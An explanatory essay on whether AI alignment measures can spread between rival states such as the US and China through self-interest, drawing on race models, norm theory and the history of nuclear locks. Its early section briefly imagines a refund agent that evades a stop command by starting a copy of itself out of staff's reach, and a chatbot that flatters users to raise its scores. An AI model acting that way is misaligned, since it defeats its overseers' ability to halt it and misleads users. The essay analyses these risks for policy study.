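# Can AI alignment norms spread through rival states' own interest in safety?

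## What does it mean for a safety norm to spread through self-interest?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what those responsible for it intend. It could become a worldwide standard through an agreement, such as a treaty or a shared code of ethics. It could also spread without one. Even governments that completely distrust each other may take the same precautions, because each wants to keep its own AI from disobeying orders, failing in a war or causing a disaster at home.

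The United States and China gave an example in November 2026. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned in the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he defended curbs on China's access to chips and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese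 models, but said that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is weak evidence of shared practice. Xinhua's account mentions no military commitment, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It does show that rivals can at least say they want the same thing from their AI systems.

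### The basic terms

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a chatbot whose developer trains it to earn high satisfaction scores. The chatbot learns to agree with everybody because agreement scores well, and it later leaves dangerous misconceptions uncorrected. This is an ordinary alignment failure, because the developer wanted the chatbot to help users. Alignment in this sense means that a system does what its developer intends, and whose intentions should count is a separate question. A censor's chatbot that reliably withholds whatever the censor wants withheld is therefore well aligned, which is why an authoritarian government can want alignment for itself.

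Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a bank issues refunds using an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. Staff notice that it is paying the wrong customers and press stop, but the payments continue because the agent has started a second copy of the job on a server they cannot reach. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which draws on 130 earlier works, sorts loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers limited harm like the bank's. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. A minister may take bounded cases very seriously and think the strict one is science fiction, so an official's concern about "loss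 of control" is hard to interpret unless we know which degree the official means.

People can also lose control even if no one's AI misbehaves. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors distinguish loss of control *of* AI, where a system gets around its constraints, from loss of control *to* AI, where people hand over one decision after another until they have no real say left.

A safety measure is any rule, test, device or procedure meant to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control. At the bank, it might be a rule that the agent cannot pay out more than a fixed sum without a clerk's approval. A state or developer adopts a measure when it puts it into practice, whatever the reason. The bank has adopted the rule whether it feared its regulator, feared its insurer or had trouble with refunds.

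A norm is a standard of conduct that actors expect of one another and criticise each other for breaking. If ten banks each cap their AI agents' payments to protect their own money, they share a practice but not yet a norm. It becomes a norm once bankers regard uncapped agents as reckless and criticise competitors for using them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) similarly distinguishes norms from other rules by their "oughtness", the shared judgement that a proper member of the group behaves this way.

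### Who inside a state wants safe AI

"Self-interest" covers at least three motives, and different people hold them.

Regime control is the desire of those in power to keep AI systems from weakening their hold. In China, it is held mainly by the Communist Party leadership, the propaganda and security organs, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services. They want systems that avoid forbidden subjects and take orders only from authorized people. They also want to prevent companies and rival factions from using AI to gain power that the central leadership cannot take away. Elected leaders have a similar concern, since they do not want military AI agents that answer to somebody else. Much of this motive takes the form of content control, meaning state rules on what an AI system may say, especially about politics. A developer could comply with such rules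 by building a model that avoids every political question but is unreliable at everything else.

Commanders, weapons buyers and test units in both the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, want reliable systems. A reliable system carries out the order and nothing beyond it, keeps working when the enemy jams or deceives it, and stops on command. Apollo Research argues that significant threats of loss of control would rule out any military use of advanced AI. That is probably too simple, because the same officers also want speed, human checks take time, and an enemy can try to forge a stop signal.

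The ministries responsible for power grids, hospitals and railways want to avoid accidents, as do the local officials who answer for disasters and the companies that pay for them. They want AI that rarely fails, and whose failures people can see and contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls worries about reliability and security a leading bottleneck to the use of AI agents in the economy, so a developer that fixes these problems sells more. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but accepted that an extinction event would devastate both the United States and China. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, added that both governments also value AI as a means of global competition, which makes aggressive joint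 action very difficult.

These motives can conflict within one government. After a serious failure, an industrial safety office wants every engineer in the country to know the details, while a propaganda office may prefer that nobody hear of it. A state with any of these motives may still decide that safety isn't worth the sacrifice when its rival cuts corners, depending on the incentives it faces.

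### Four ways a measure can arrive

Independent discovery requires nothing from the adversary. Engineers in two countries build similar machines, run into the same fault and find the same fix. For example, anyone who gives an AI agent access to a bank account will eventually think of a spending limit.

States also learn from accidents. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors point to aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where sophisticated systems exceeded their operators' ability to intervene, despite extensive testing. States learn less from an accident abroad than from one at home, because news of it has to get out and officials have to believe that their own system could fail in the same way. They can always blame the other country's bad workmanship instead.

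Published work is easy to copy, and researchers cannot choose who reads it. The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A publicly available companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Casper and Mindermann argue that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what is learned, benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. But the contributors took part as individuals, most of them with a professional interest in safety, so the document is better evidence of what researchers accept than of what governments will do. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers had not adopted them.

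In deliberate transfer, one government gives its rival a safety design or know-how. An obvious candidate from the nuclear age is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Transfer is the most demanding route for both sides, because the recipient must believe that what it receives contains no trap, and the giver must accept that making an enemy weapon more dependable may also make it more usable.

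These routes are hard for an outsider to tell apart. If Beijing and Washington have identical rules, one may have copied the other, or each may have arrived at them independently. Telling which happened requires looking at dates, borrowed wording and who had read what.

### From adoption to norm

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle with three stages. In *emergence*, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong or a new one is required. If enough states are persuaded, the norm reaches a tipping point, though many never do. A *cascade* follows, in which governments join because others have. They want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In *internalisation*, the standard seems so obvious that hardly anyone debates it. Women's suffrage is their main illustration. From 1848 it took more than eighty years for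 twenty states to adopt it, and until then none had done so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. In the next twenty years some forty-eight more adopted it, including countries that faced no such pressure.

Self-interest can help a norm develop at two points, first through persuasion and later through habit. Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who helped found the Red Cross, had to convince commanders that sparing the wounded was compatible with their war aims, so that norm began partly with an appeal to interest. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that professional training and repeated practice play a large part in the last stage of a norm's development. An army might fit its drones with a stop control for purely selfish reasons, and twenty years later its officers, who have never trained without one, might consider a drone that lacks it a disgrace. They would then be ready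 to criticise other armies for leaving it out, which would make the stop control a norm.

A safety measure adopted out of self-interest may not spread as a norm. If an army keeps its stop control secret, other countries cannot copy it or come to expect it, and the army cannot easily criticize others for lacking one. A measure that suits only one regime's fears, such as a list of banned political topics, is of little use to a government with different fears.

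The number of states that accept a norm also matters less for AI than for weapons such as land mines. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states accept them, but they add that some states are critical, meaning that the norm's goal fails without them. Petrova shows that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions spread although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and she argues that great-power opposition can even help. Every country that gives up its mines reduces the number of mines, but sixty countries that build no frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could all promise to test such models and change very little.

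### Do norms add anything?

On the interest-based view of world politics, a state adopts a measure when it serves the state's interests and drops it when it no longer does, and talk of proper conduct explains nothing. Finnemore and Sikkink trace how realists, the school that puts power first, came to treat states as maximisers of utility, defined in material terms. They reply that norms and self-interest are not opposed, because people pursue norms with cold calculation, and norms change what governments think their interests are. That seems right, but it makes the dispute harder to settle, because almost any behaviour now fits both accounts.

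The best way to tell a norm from self-interest is to see whether a state keeps a safety measure that has become a disadvantage. Suppose an army requires human approval for each strike, and its rival then fields a faster system that needs none. The interest-based view predicts that the army will quietly drop the requirement. If the requirement survives, the reason could be a norm, but it could also be bureaucratic inertia or some benefit that outsiders cannot see. Evidence for a norm is stronger if the government also criticises its friends as well as its enemies for lacking the measure, and feels obliged to excuse its own breaches. Finnemore and Sikkink note that Washington kept explaining why it needed land mines in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if no norm against them existed. Statements that require no sacrifice are weaker evidence, and Xi's sentence about human control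 has so far required none from China. Where a measure never becomes a disadvantage, the interest-based and norm-based views predict the same conduct, so the evidence cannot distinguish between them.

### Six practices to look for

"Safety" is too vague to look for in a foreign laboratory or army. Six practices are specific enough:

1. *Testing before release.* A laboratory tries to make a new model fail, deceive or assist an attack before customers get it, and an army tries out a drone under jamming before any unit takes it into the field.
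2. *Keeping the means to interrupt a system.* Operators can halt a running agent, through a channel that the agent itself cannot alter.
3. *Human decision over nuclear and lethal force.* In an army, a person with the authority and the time to refuse makes the decision, which excludes a soldier who merely clicks through a machine's list.
4. *Incident reporting.* A laboratory or a military unit tells someone outside its own walls about failures and near misses, the embarrassing ones included.
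5. *Safeguards against misuse by outsiders.* A laboratory keeps criminals and terrorists from using its model to build weapons or break into networks. This is hardest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, modify and run, because users can strip out many of the safeguards.
6. *Holding back development when control cannot be shown.* A laboratory delays training or releasing a model, and an army delays fielding a system, until it can demonstrate that people are able to control it.

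The Singapore Consensus supports much of this list. Its ten principles for agents include validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight, and its research priorities include incident reporting and safeguards against misuse. None of the ten principles has a heading about pausing development. Apollo Research comes closer by advising readiness to forgo deployments whose risk is unacceptable. Competition with a rival also matters most in decisions about holding back. When Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned, ABC News reported, that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

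## When does making its own AI safer pay a state, whatever its rival does?

A government that cares about nobody else still loses something when its own AI fails. On purely selfish grounds, it should adopt a safety measure if

*fall in the probability of an accident × the state's own loss > cost of the measure.*

The cost includes money, staff and any speed the state gives up. The measure is worthwhile for the world as a whole whenever the same fall in probability, multiplied by everyone's loss, exceeds the cost. The two tests can give different results if part of the damage would fall abroad.

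Suppose a testing programme for military AI agents would cut the risk of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, and an accident would cost the state 100 and other countries 300. The programme is worth 2 to the state (2% of 100) and 6 to other countries (2% of 300). If it costs 1, the state adopts it, and other countries gain 6 without paying. If it costs 5, the state declines, even though the total benefit of 8 exceeds the cost.

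Doubt about whether the tests work can change the answer even at the lower price of 1. If officials see only an even chance that they work, the expected fall is 1 point, which is worth 1 to the state, so the programme only breaks even. A close race adds to the cost. Suppose testing takes two months, the delay raises the rival's chance of fielding its system first by 3 percentage points, and the state would count this defeat as a loss of 100. The delay then adds an expected loss of 3 to the price of 1, and the state skips the tests because the total is 4. A state that is years ahead or hopelessly behind loses almost nothing in two months and would run the tests.

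### Three strategic situations

Now suppose a rival faces the same choice. States A and B are alike, and an accident causes losses of 300 to other countries, of which 100 falls on the rival and 200 on third countries. Each state's programme is then worth 2 to itself and 2 to its rival. In the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and both get 0 if neither adopts the programme.

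If the programme costs 1, safety pays regardless:

| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A gains 1 by adopting, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Neither needs to trust the other or even know what it is doing. Of the six practices, keeping the means to interrupt a system fits this case best, because an operator needs a stop control for its own purposes and can usually have one without giving up much. Basic testing also fits, as does keeping decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, since a missile that launches without orders endangers its owner first. Reporting incidents to a domestic regulator probably fits too, although the officials who would be blamed may disagree.

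Other measures pay only if the rival also adopts them. Suppose that the programme still costs 1, but that a state adopting it alone falls behind and loses a further 3:

| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

A's best reply is now to copy B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each leave to chase a hare. Both states want the top left corner, but neither will choose its part if it doubts that the other will do the same. Testing a frontier model for months before release fits this pattern. So does sharing incident reports across borders, because two states that report can learn from each other, while a state that reports alone mostly reveals its weaknesses.

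In the prisoner's dilemma, each gains by skipping the measure. Here the programme costs 3 and nobody falls behind:

| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it skips the safety measure. The same is true for B, so both skip it and get 0, when they could both have had 1. Safeguards against misuse by outsiders tend to have these payoffs when most of the likely victims live abroad. Requiring a human to decide on lethal force may too, if battles move so fast that waiting for the decision would lose them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt but limits on autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a defence minister does best by accelerating while the rival does not.

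Holding back development is the hardest of the six to classify. In the stag hunt above, a state that skipped alone gained nothing by pulling ahead. If it valued the lead at 2, skipping alone would be worth 4, more than the 3 from mutual adoption, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments can both hold back if they mainly fear falling behind, but not if they want to dominate each other, unless something else changes their payoffs.

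The two states would refuse a programme that costs each of them 5, even under a perfectly enforced treaty between them. If both adopted it, each would pay 5 and get only 4, because half of the total benefit would go to third countries.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

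A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that trims its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the amount trimmed divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is enmity. But the team also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls with more enmity or more teams, and rises with *μ*, because cutting corners helps less when skill matters more to who wins.

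Knowledge makes matters worse. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety just far enough to stop the runner-up from profiting by a challenge, and if the two are nearly level it gives up almost all of it. For two teams and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

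| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

With five teams at full enmity, even the ignorant ones run a risk of 60%.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety always slows a team down, that there is one winner, and that only the winner's AI can do harm. They also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which leaves out anyone who thinks defeat would be bad but extinction far worse.

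The finding about information is also fragile. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. Rivals who see each other's capabilities may then find a wide gap and relax, or a narrow one and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect usually outweighs the second, and that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly decides the race.

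### How bad is a catastrophe compared with losing?

Most of the models from 2025 and 2026 allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat, and in many of these, states can have reason to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. Arriving first is worth *A* and arriving second is worth *B*. A country that accelerates alone cuts its rival's chance of arriving first from one half to *x*, and if either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*, and a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable,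 if *c* is larger. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, for example, mutual restraint is stable if *c* is more than 1.6.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an even simpler threshold for when the race becomes a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% probability of doom is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. How much a state would hate to lose does not affect the threshold, which depends only on whether a state would build the AI when its rival doesn't.

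In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also describe conditions in which a state would pause even if its rival raced. They assume that racing toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. By their formulas, if two states are evenly matched, the winner gets everything and there is little doubt about the technology, both race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is ahead, it may pause for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it.

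That is the most encouraging result for self-interest in this literature, but it depends on what "pausing" means. In the same example, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races, so pausing here means developing carefully. It lowers the total risk because the careful state sometimes wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that states race as if the danger weren't there, however large it is. In that model the catastrophe hits all players alike, so its size cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival move first. A similar problem arises in the model by Abraham and his co-authors once a rival accelerates, since both countries then bear *c* in full and slowing down does not make either safer. Their model therefore rules out, by assumption, any case where a state benefits from safety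 whatever its rival does.

So the models disagree mainly about whether a state's caution reduces the danger it faces. It clearly does when an accident would be confined to the state's own power grid or drones. But a superintelligence that escapes control may do its victims much the same harm whichever state's laboratory it came from, and in that case restraint helps a state only if it also slows the rival or keeps the less careful side from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and that racing is against a state's own interest partly for this reason.

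In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), when no firm's restraint makes much difference, firms can keep racing even after the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained in an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same article notes that if a firm could convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well.

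### What changes over time

States in an AI race can react to each other over several years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises only when the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. If that danger is low, both firms earn more by racing than by holding back. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable outcomes. If it is high, permanent racing by both firms is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Each firm counts only its own lost profits, so the model assumes strict self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

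They also find that secrecy hurts safety, whereas in "Racing to the Precipice" it helped. The results differ because their firms can respond to a rival's cheating. If a firm can hide its progress for some months, it can build a lead before the other notices, which makes cheating more attractive. Information about who is ahead may therefore encourage recklessness in a one-off race but support restraint in a long contest, if the rivals see it in time.

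A leader has some room to slow down by itself, because a follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. In an illustrative scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. But Gan also found that some rules that reduce a leader's own risk, such as a monthly ceiling on that risk, can raise the risk for the world. These rules slow the leader late in the race, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous.

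People may not weigh risks the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players in the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, although self-interested players should have been more careful at 90%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices was weaker than the title suggests, since the main effect was only just statistically significant in one full analysis and not in another. Governments have more time and advice than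 the 338 people in the analysis, but these players responded more to their rival than to their own risk, even though they had every selfish reason to respond to that risk.

### Is an uncontrolled AI useless to its owner?

An optimist could object to the assumption, shared by all these models, that safety slows development. On this view, an AI is useless to an owner who cannot control it, so anyone who wants powerful AI must also want alignment, and competition should make them want it more. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Armstrong and his co-authors, made a mild form of this argument, suggesting that developers have reason to be safe "at least in some regards" because otherwise their systems won't be effective in the real world.

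A state always gains from a measure that makes its AI both safer and more useful, whatever its rival does. No army, for example, wants a drone that attacks its own side. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents one of the most pessimistic models of this competition. In it, states care only about their capability relative to their rival's and ignore accidents. Even so, competition pushes alignment down only as far as a "minimum viable floor".

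The strong form fails because an AI can be very useful long before it is safe. For example, an agent might complete 999 tasks and botch one. Each success is worth 1 unit to its owner, and the failure does 50 units of harm to the owner and 5,000 to other people. The owner comes out 949 units ahead and keeps the agent running, even though the world as a whole is 4,051 units worse off.

Even when an AI system's owner would bear the whole loss from a failure, the fault may stay hidden until late, and owners pay for the control they can check. A military planning system that would fail only in a real war can pass every peacetime exercise. Fixing such a fault takes time and brings no visible improvement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this problem will grow as AI systems become capable of more than people can verify, and points out that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while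 misalignment is a future one. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are delayed or hard to trace.

Rulers can also misjudge the risk. As Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge, they act on what they believe, so a government that underestimates the probability of catastrophe won't be restrained by the true one. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and its real probability is 15%. In the LessWrong model, a leader who believes 15% is in a stag hunt and can agree to stop, but one whose advisers say 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma and builds. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the example of a state that is 90% confident of controlling superintelligence to argue that restraint is strategically sound. A leader in a hurry could just as easily take that 90% to mean the problem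 is nearly solved. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly recognise the danger, but most of their evidence is open letters, American polls and Western policy, which are weak evidence of what officials in Beijing or Moscow believe.

Finally, some measures make an AI more obedient without making it much safer. A ruler may pay generously for an AI that takes orders only from the right people and never insults the party, and then order it to do something reckless. A cyberweapon that does what its owner wants is well aligned, but thieves can still steal it, and it can start a war that nobody planned. Better control can even encourage such risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, showed that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can lead rivals to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone, which can cancel or outweigh the benefit. For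 example, an army that trusts its ability to stop its drones may send out ones it would otherwise have kept in the hangar.

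## Why did the Soviet Union lock its nuclear weapons, and did China follow?

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, an American defence official publicly described the permissive action link (PAL), a new kind of lock for nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would install something similar. Both governments had selfish reasons to want PALs on Soviet missiles. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders might destroy an American city and would drag his own country into a war its leaders had not chosen.

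Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) uses archives and 20 interviews to study four cases where the United States could have helped another nuclear power with technology of this kind: the Soviet Union in the 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan from 1998 to 2003 and Russia from 1994 to 2007. The United States helped the Soviet Union and Russia, but it did not give PALs to China or Pakistan.

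### How the locks work

Nuclear engineers distinguish safety, which prevents accidental detonation, from security, which prevents unauthorized use. In the basic safety design described by the reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive (1997), a barrier around an "exclusion zone" keeps electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion. Electricity can enter only through a "strong link", a switch that stays open until the arming system closes it. A "weak link" is designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link can give way. Sensors also check for the acceleration or free fall of a real delivery, so a bomb that rolls off a truck does not detonate.

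Accidents have tested these devices. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996) says that a plane crash in North Carolina triggered five of the six devices needed for a nuclear detonation. Nobody had tried to use that bomb, so the crew's loyalty made no difference.

PALs guard against disloyal or desperate people. The earliest, from 1962, were electromechanical switches that blocked a weapon's arming circuit until someone entered a four-digit code, which was kept at a higher headquarters rather than with the crew. Such a lock mainly delays a thief. Someone who tries one code every ten seconds gets through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, and a skilled thief might open the casing and wire around the switch.

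Later designs made both methods much harder. Codes grew to six digits and then twelve, and a weapon could disable itself after a few wrong entries. If a six-digit lock allows ten attempts, a thief who guesses has one chance in 100,000 of opening it. Designers also built the lock deep into the weapon, so that nobody could bypass it without wrecking the weapon. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes one designer as saying that bypassing a PAL should be like removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

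Bellovin notes that the original motive for PALs was to control America's allies, though he also lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue or pressured American troops among the threats a PAL should stop. American bombs were kept on allied bases in Europe, and the United States did not want an allied crew to be able to use them on its own. So the United States also adopted PALs out of self-interest, and because it distrusted its allies.

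A PAL keeps a weapon under the control of whoever is in charge, which is alignment in the narrow sense. It does not protect against a reckless or mistaken order from a leader who has the code.

### Did the Americans persuade Moscow?

The official was John McNaughton, general counsel of the Defense Department. Ding writes that Americans raised the subject with Soviet participants in 1963 at Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs could talk unofficially. He also reports that specialists believe Soviet weapons had such locks by the end of the 1960s. Frketic and his co-authors, four American officers, also count the Soviet Union among the countries Washington helped, and they trace the policy to John F. Kennedy's fear of "war by accident".

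The evidence is strong for the American side of this history but weaker for the Soviet side. McNaughton spoke in public, and the Pugwash talks brought Soviet scientists together with people who knew about PALs. The timing also fits, since the Soviet locks seem to have come after McNaughton's speech. But the claim about what Soviet weapons contained rests on belief rather than inspection, and Russia has not opened the design records that could show where its engineers got the idea. Ding also uses a later article by Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. The article is valuable as Soviet testimony, but a commander writing for publication had every reason to make his missiles sound well guarded.

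Moscow would probably have wanted tighter control even without American advice, because its leaders already had reason to fear a general with a usable bomb. Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed his defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, in 1957, partly because he feared Zhukov's power. During the Cuban crisis, Soviet troops on the island had nuclear warheads, and Moscow had to remind their commander by cable not to use them without its permission.

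McNaughton could still have influenced which method the Soviet Union chose and when. A government can control its warheads by posting political police beside them, storing them far from the missiles or fitting a coded switch. Knowing that American engineers had made the switch work, and that American generals had accepted it, would have helped anyone in Moscow arguing for one. So the American description most likely hastened a measure that Soviet leaders already had reason to adopt. The description revealed nothing about how to build a better warhead, and the United States would have lost very little if Moscow had ignored it.

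### China asks for help

Chinese leaders had at least as much reason as Soviet leaders to worry about their officers. Ding recounts a threat in 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, to seize nuclear facilities in Xinjiang, the western region where China tested its bombs. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) reports that in the same year the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, took direct control of the missile force's development, deployment and operations, while the other services received their orders through regional commands.

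The worry returned in 1989, when the commander of the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. In the 1990s, Chinese weapons scientists needed no persuading that PALs were worthwhile, and they repeatedly asked the United States for help with them. Cunningham identifies these scientists as members of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, and says they wanted the devices as an additional safeguard against unauthorised use.

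American officials hesitated and never agreed. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange programme in the mid-1990s, but it had little time to develop. In 1999 a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs. After that, few officials in Washington would have wanted to defend a plan to show Chinese weapons scientists how American warheads are locked.

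It is still unclear whether China has PALs. Cunningham thinks China probably has some kind of technical control, developed through its own work, Russian help or both, though she says very little is known about it. If she is right, the American refusal to help delayed the control or changed its design but did not prevent it.

### Warheads in the mountains

Until the 1990s, China guarded against unauthorized nuclear launches mainly by keeping its warheads away from its missiles. The warheads were in a central depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province, and the missiles were with their brigades elsewhere. Warheads left the depot only if the Central Military Commission and the Politburo, the party's leading body, raised the alert level. A brigade commander could not have launched a nuclear attack without the help of the people who guarded the warheads.

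This arrangement needs no electronics or foreign help, but it makes the force more vulnerable, because an enemy who strikes first may hit the warheads in the depot or on the road. Cunningham describes a choice between negative control, which prevents use without orders, and positive control, which ensures use when the order comes. She writes that Chinese leaders chose strict control whenever it conflicted with the survival of the missile force. They kept the warheads apart from the missiles even after they had probably acquired technical locks, which in her view would have made the practice redundant.

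This system does not work for submarines, because a submarine at sea cannot collect its warheads from a mountain when a crisis begins. If its communications fail, Beijing also cannot send an officer to deliver orders by hand, the last resort for missile units on land.

The newest reports suggest the practice mostly survives but is under pressure. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think it stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. A few land-based missiles may carry warheads during exercises. Some American officials have told Kristensen and his colleagues that submarines on patrol also carry them, though nobody has confirmed it. In its April 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), China said its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" and raise it only on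 the order of the Central Military Commission.

In its December 2025 report, however, the Pentagon assessed that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with long-range missiles, very likely to support "early warning counterstrike" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). In that posture, China would launch after detecting an attack but before the first enemy warhead arrived. The same report gives times of 90 seconds to detect a missile and three to four minutes to raise the alarm (Erickson, 2025). Choi (2026) reports in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also thinks China may be deploying more of its warheads.

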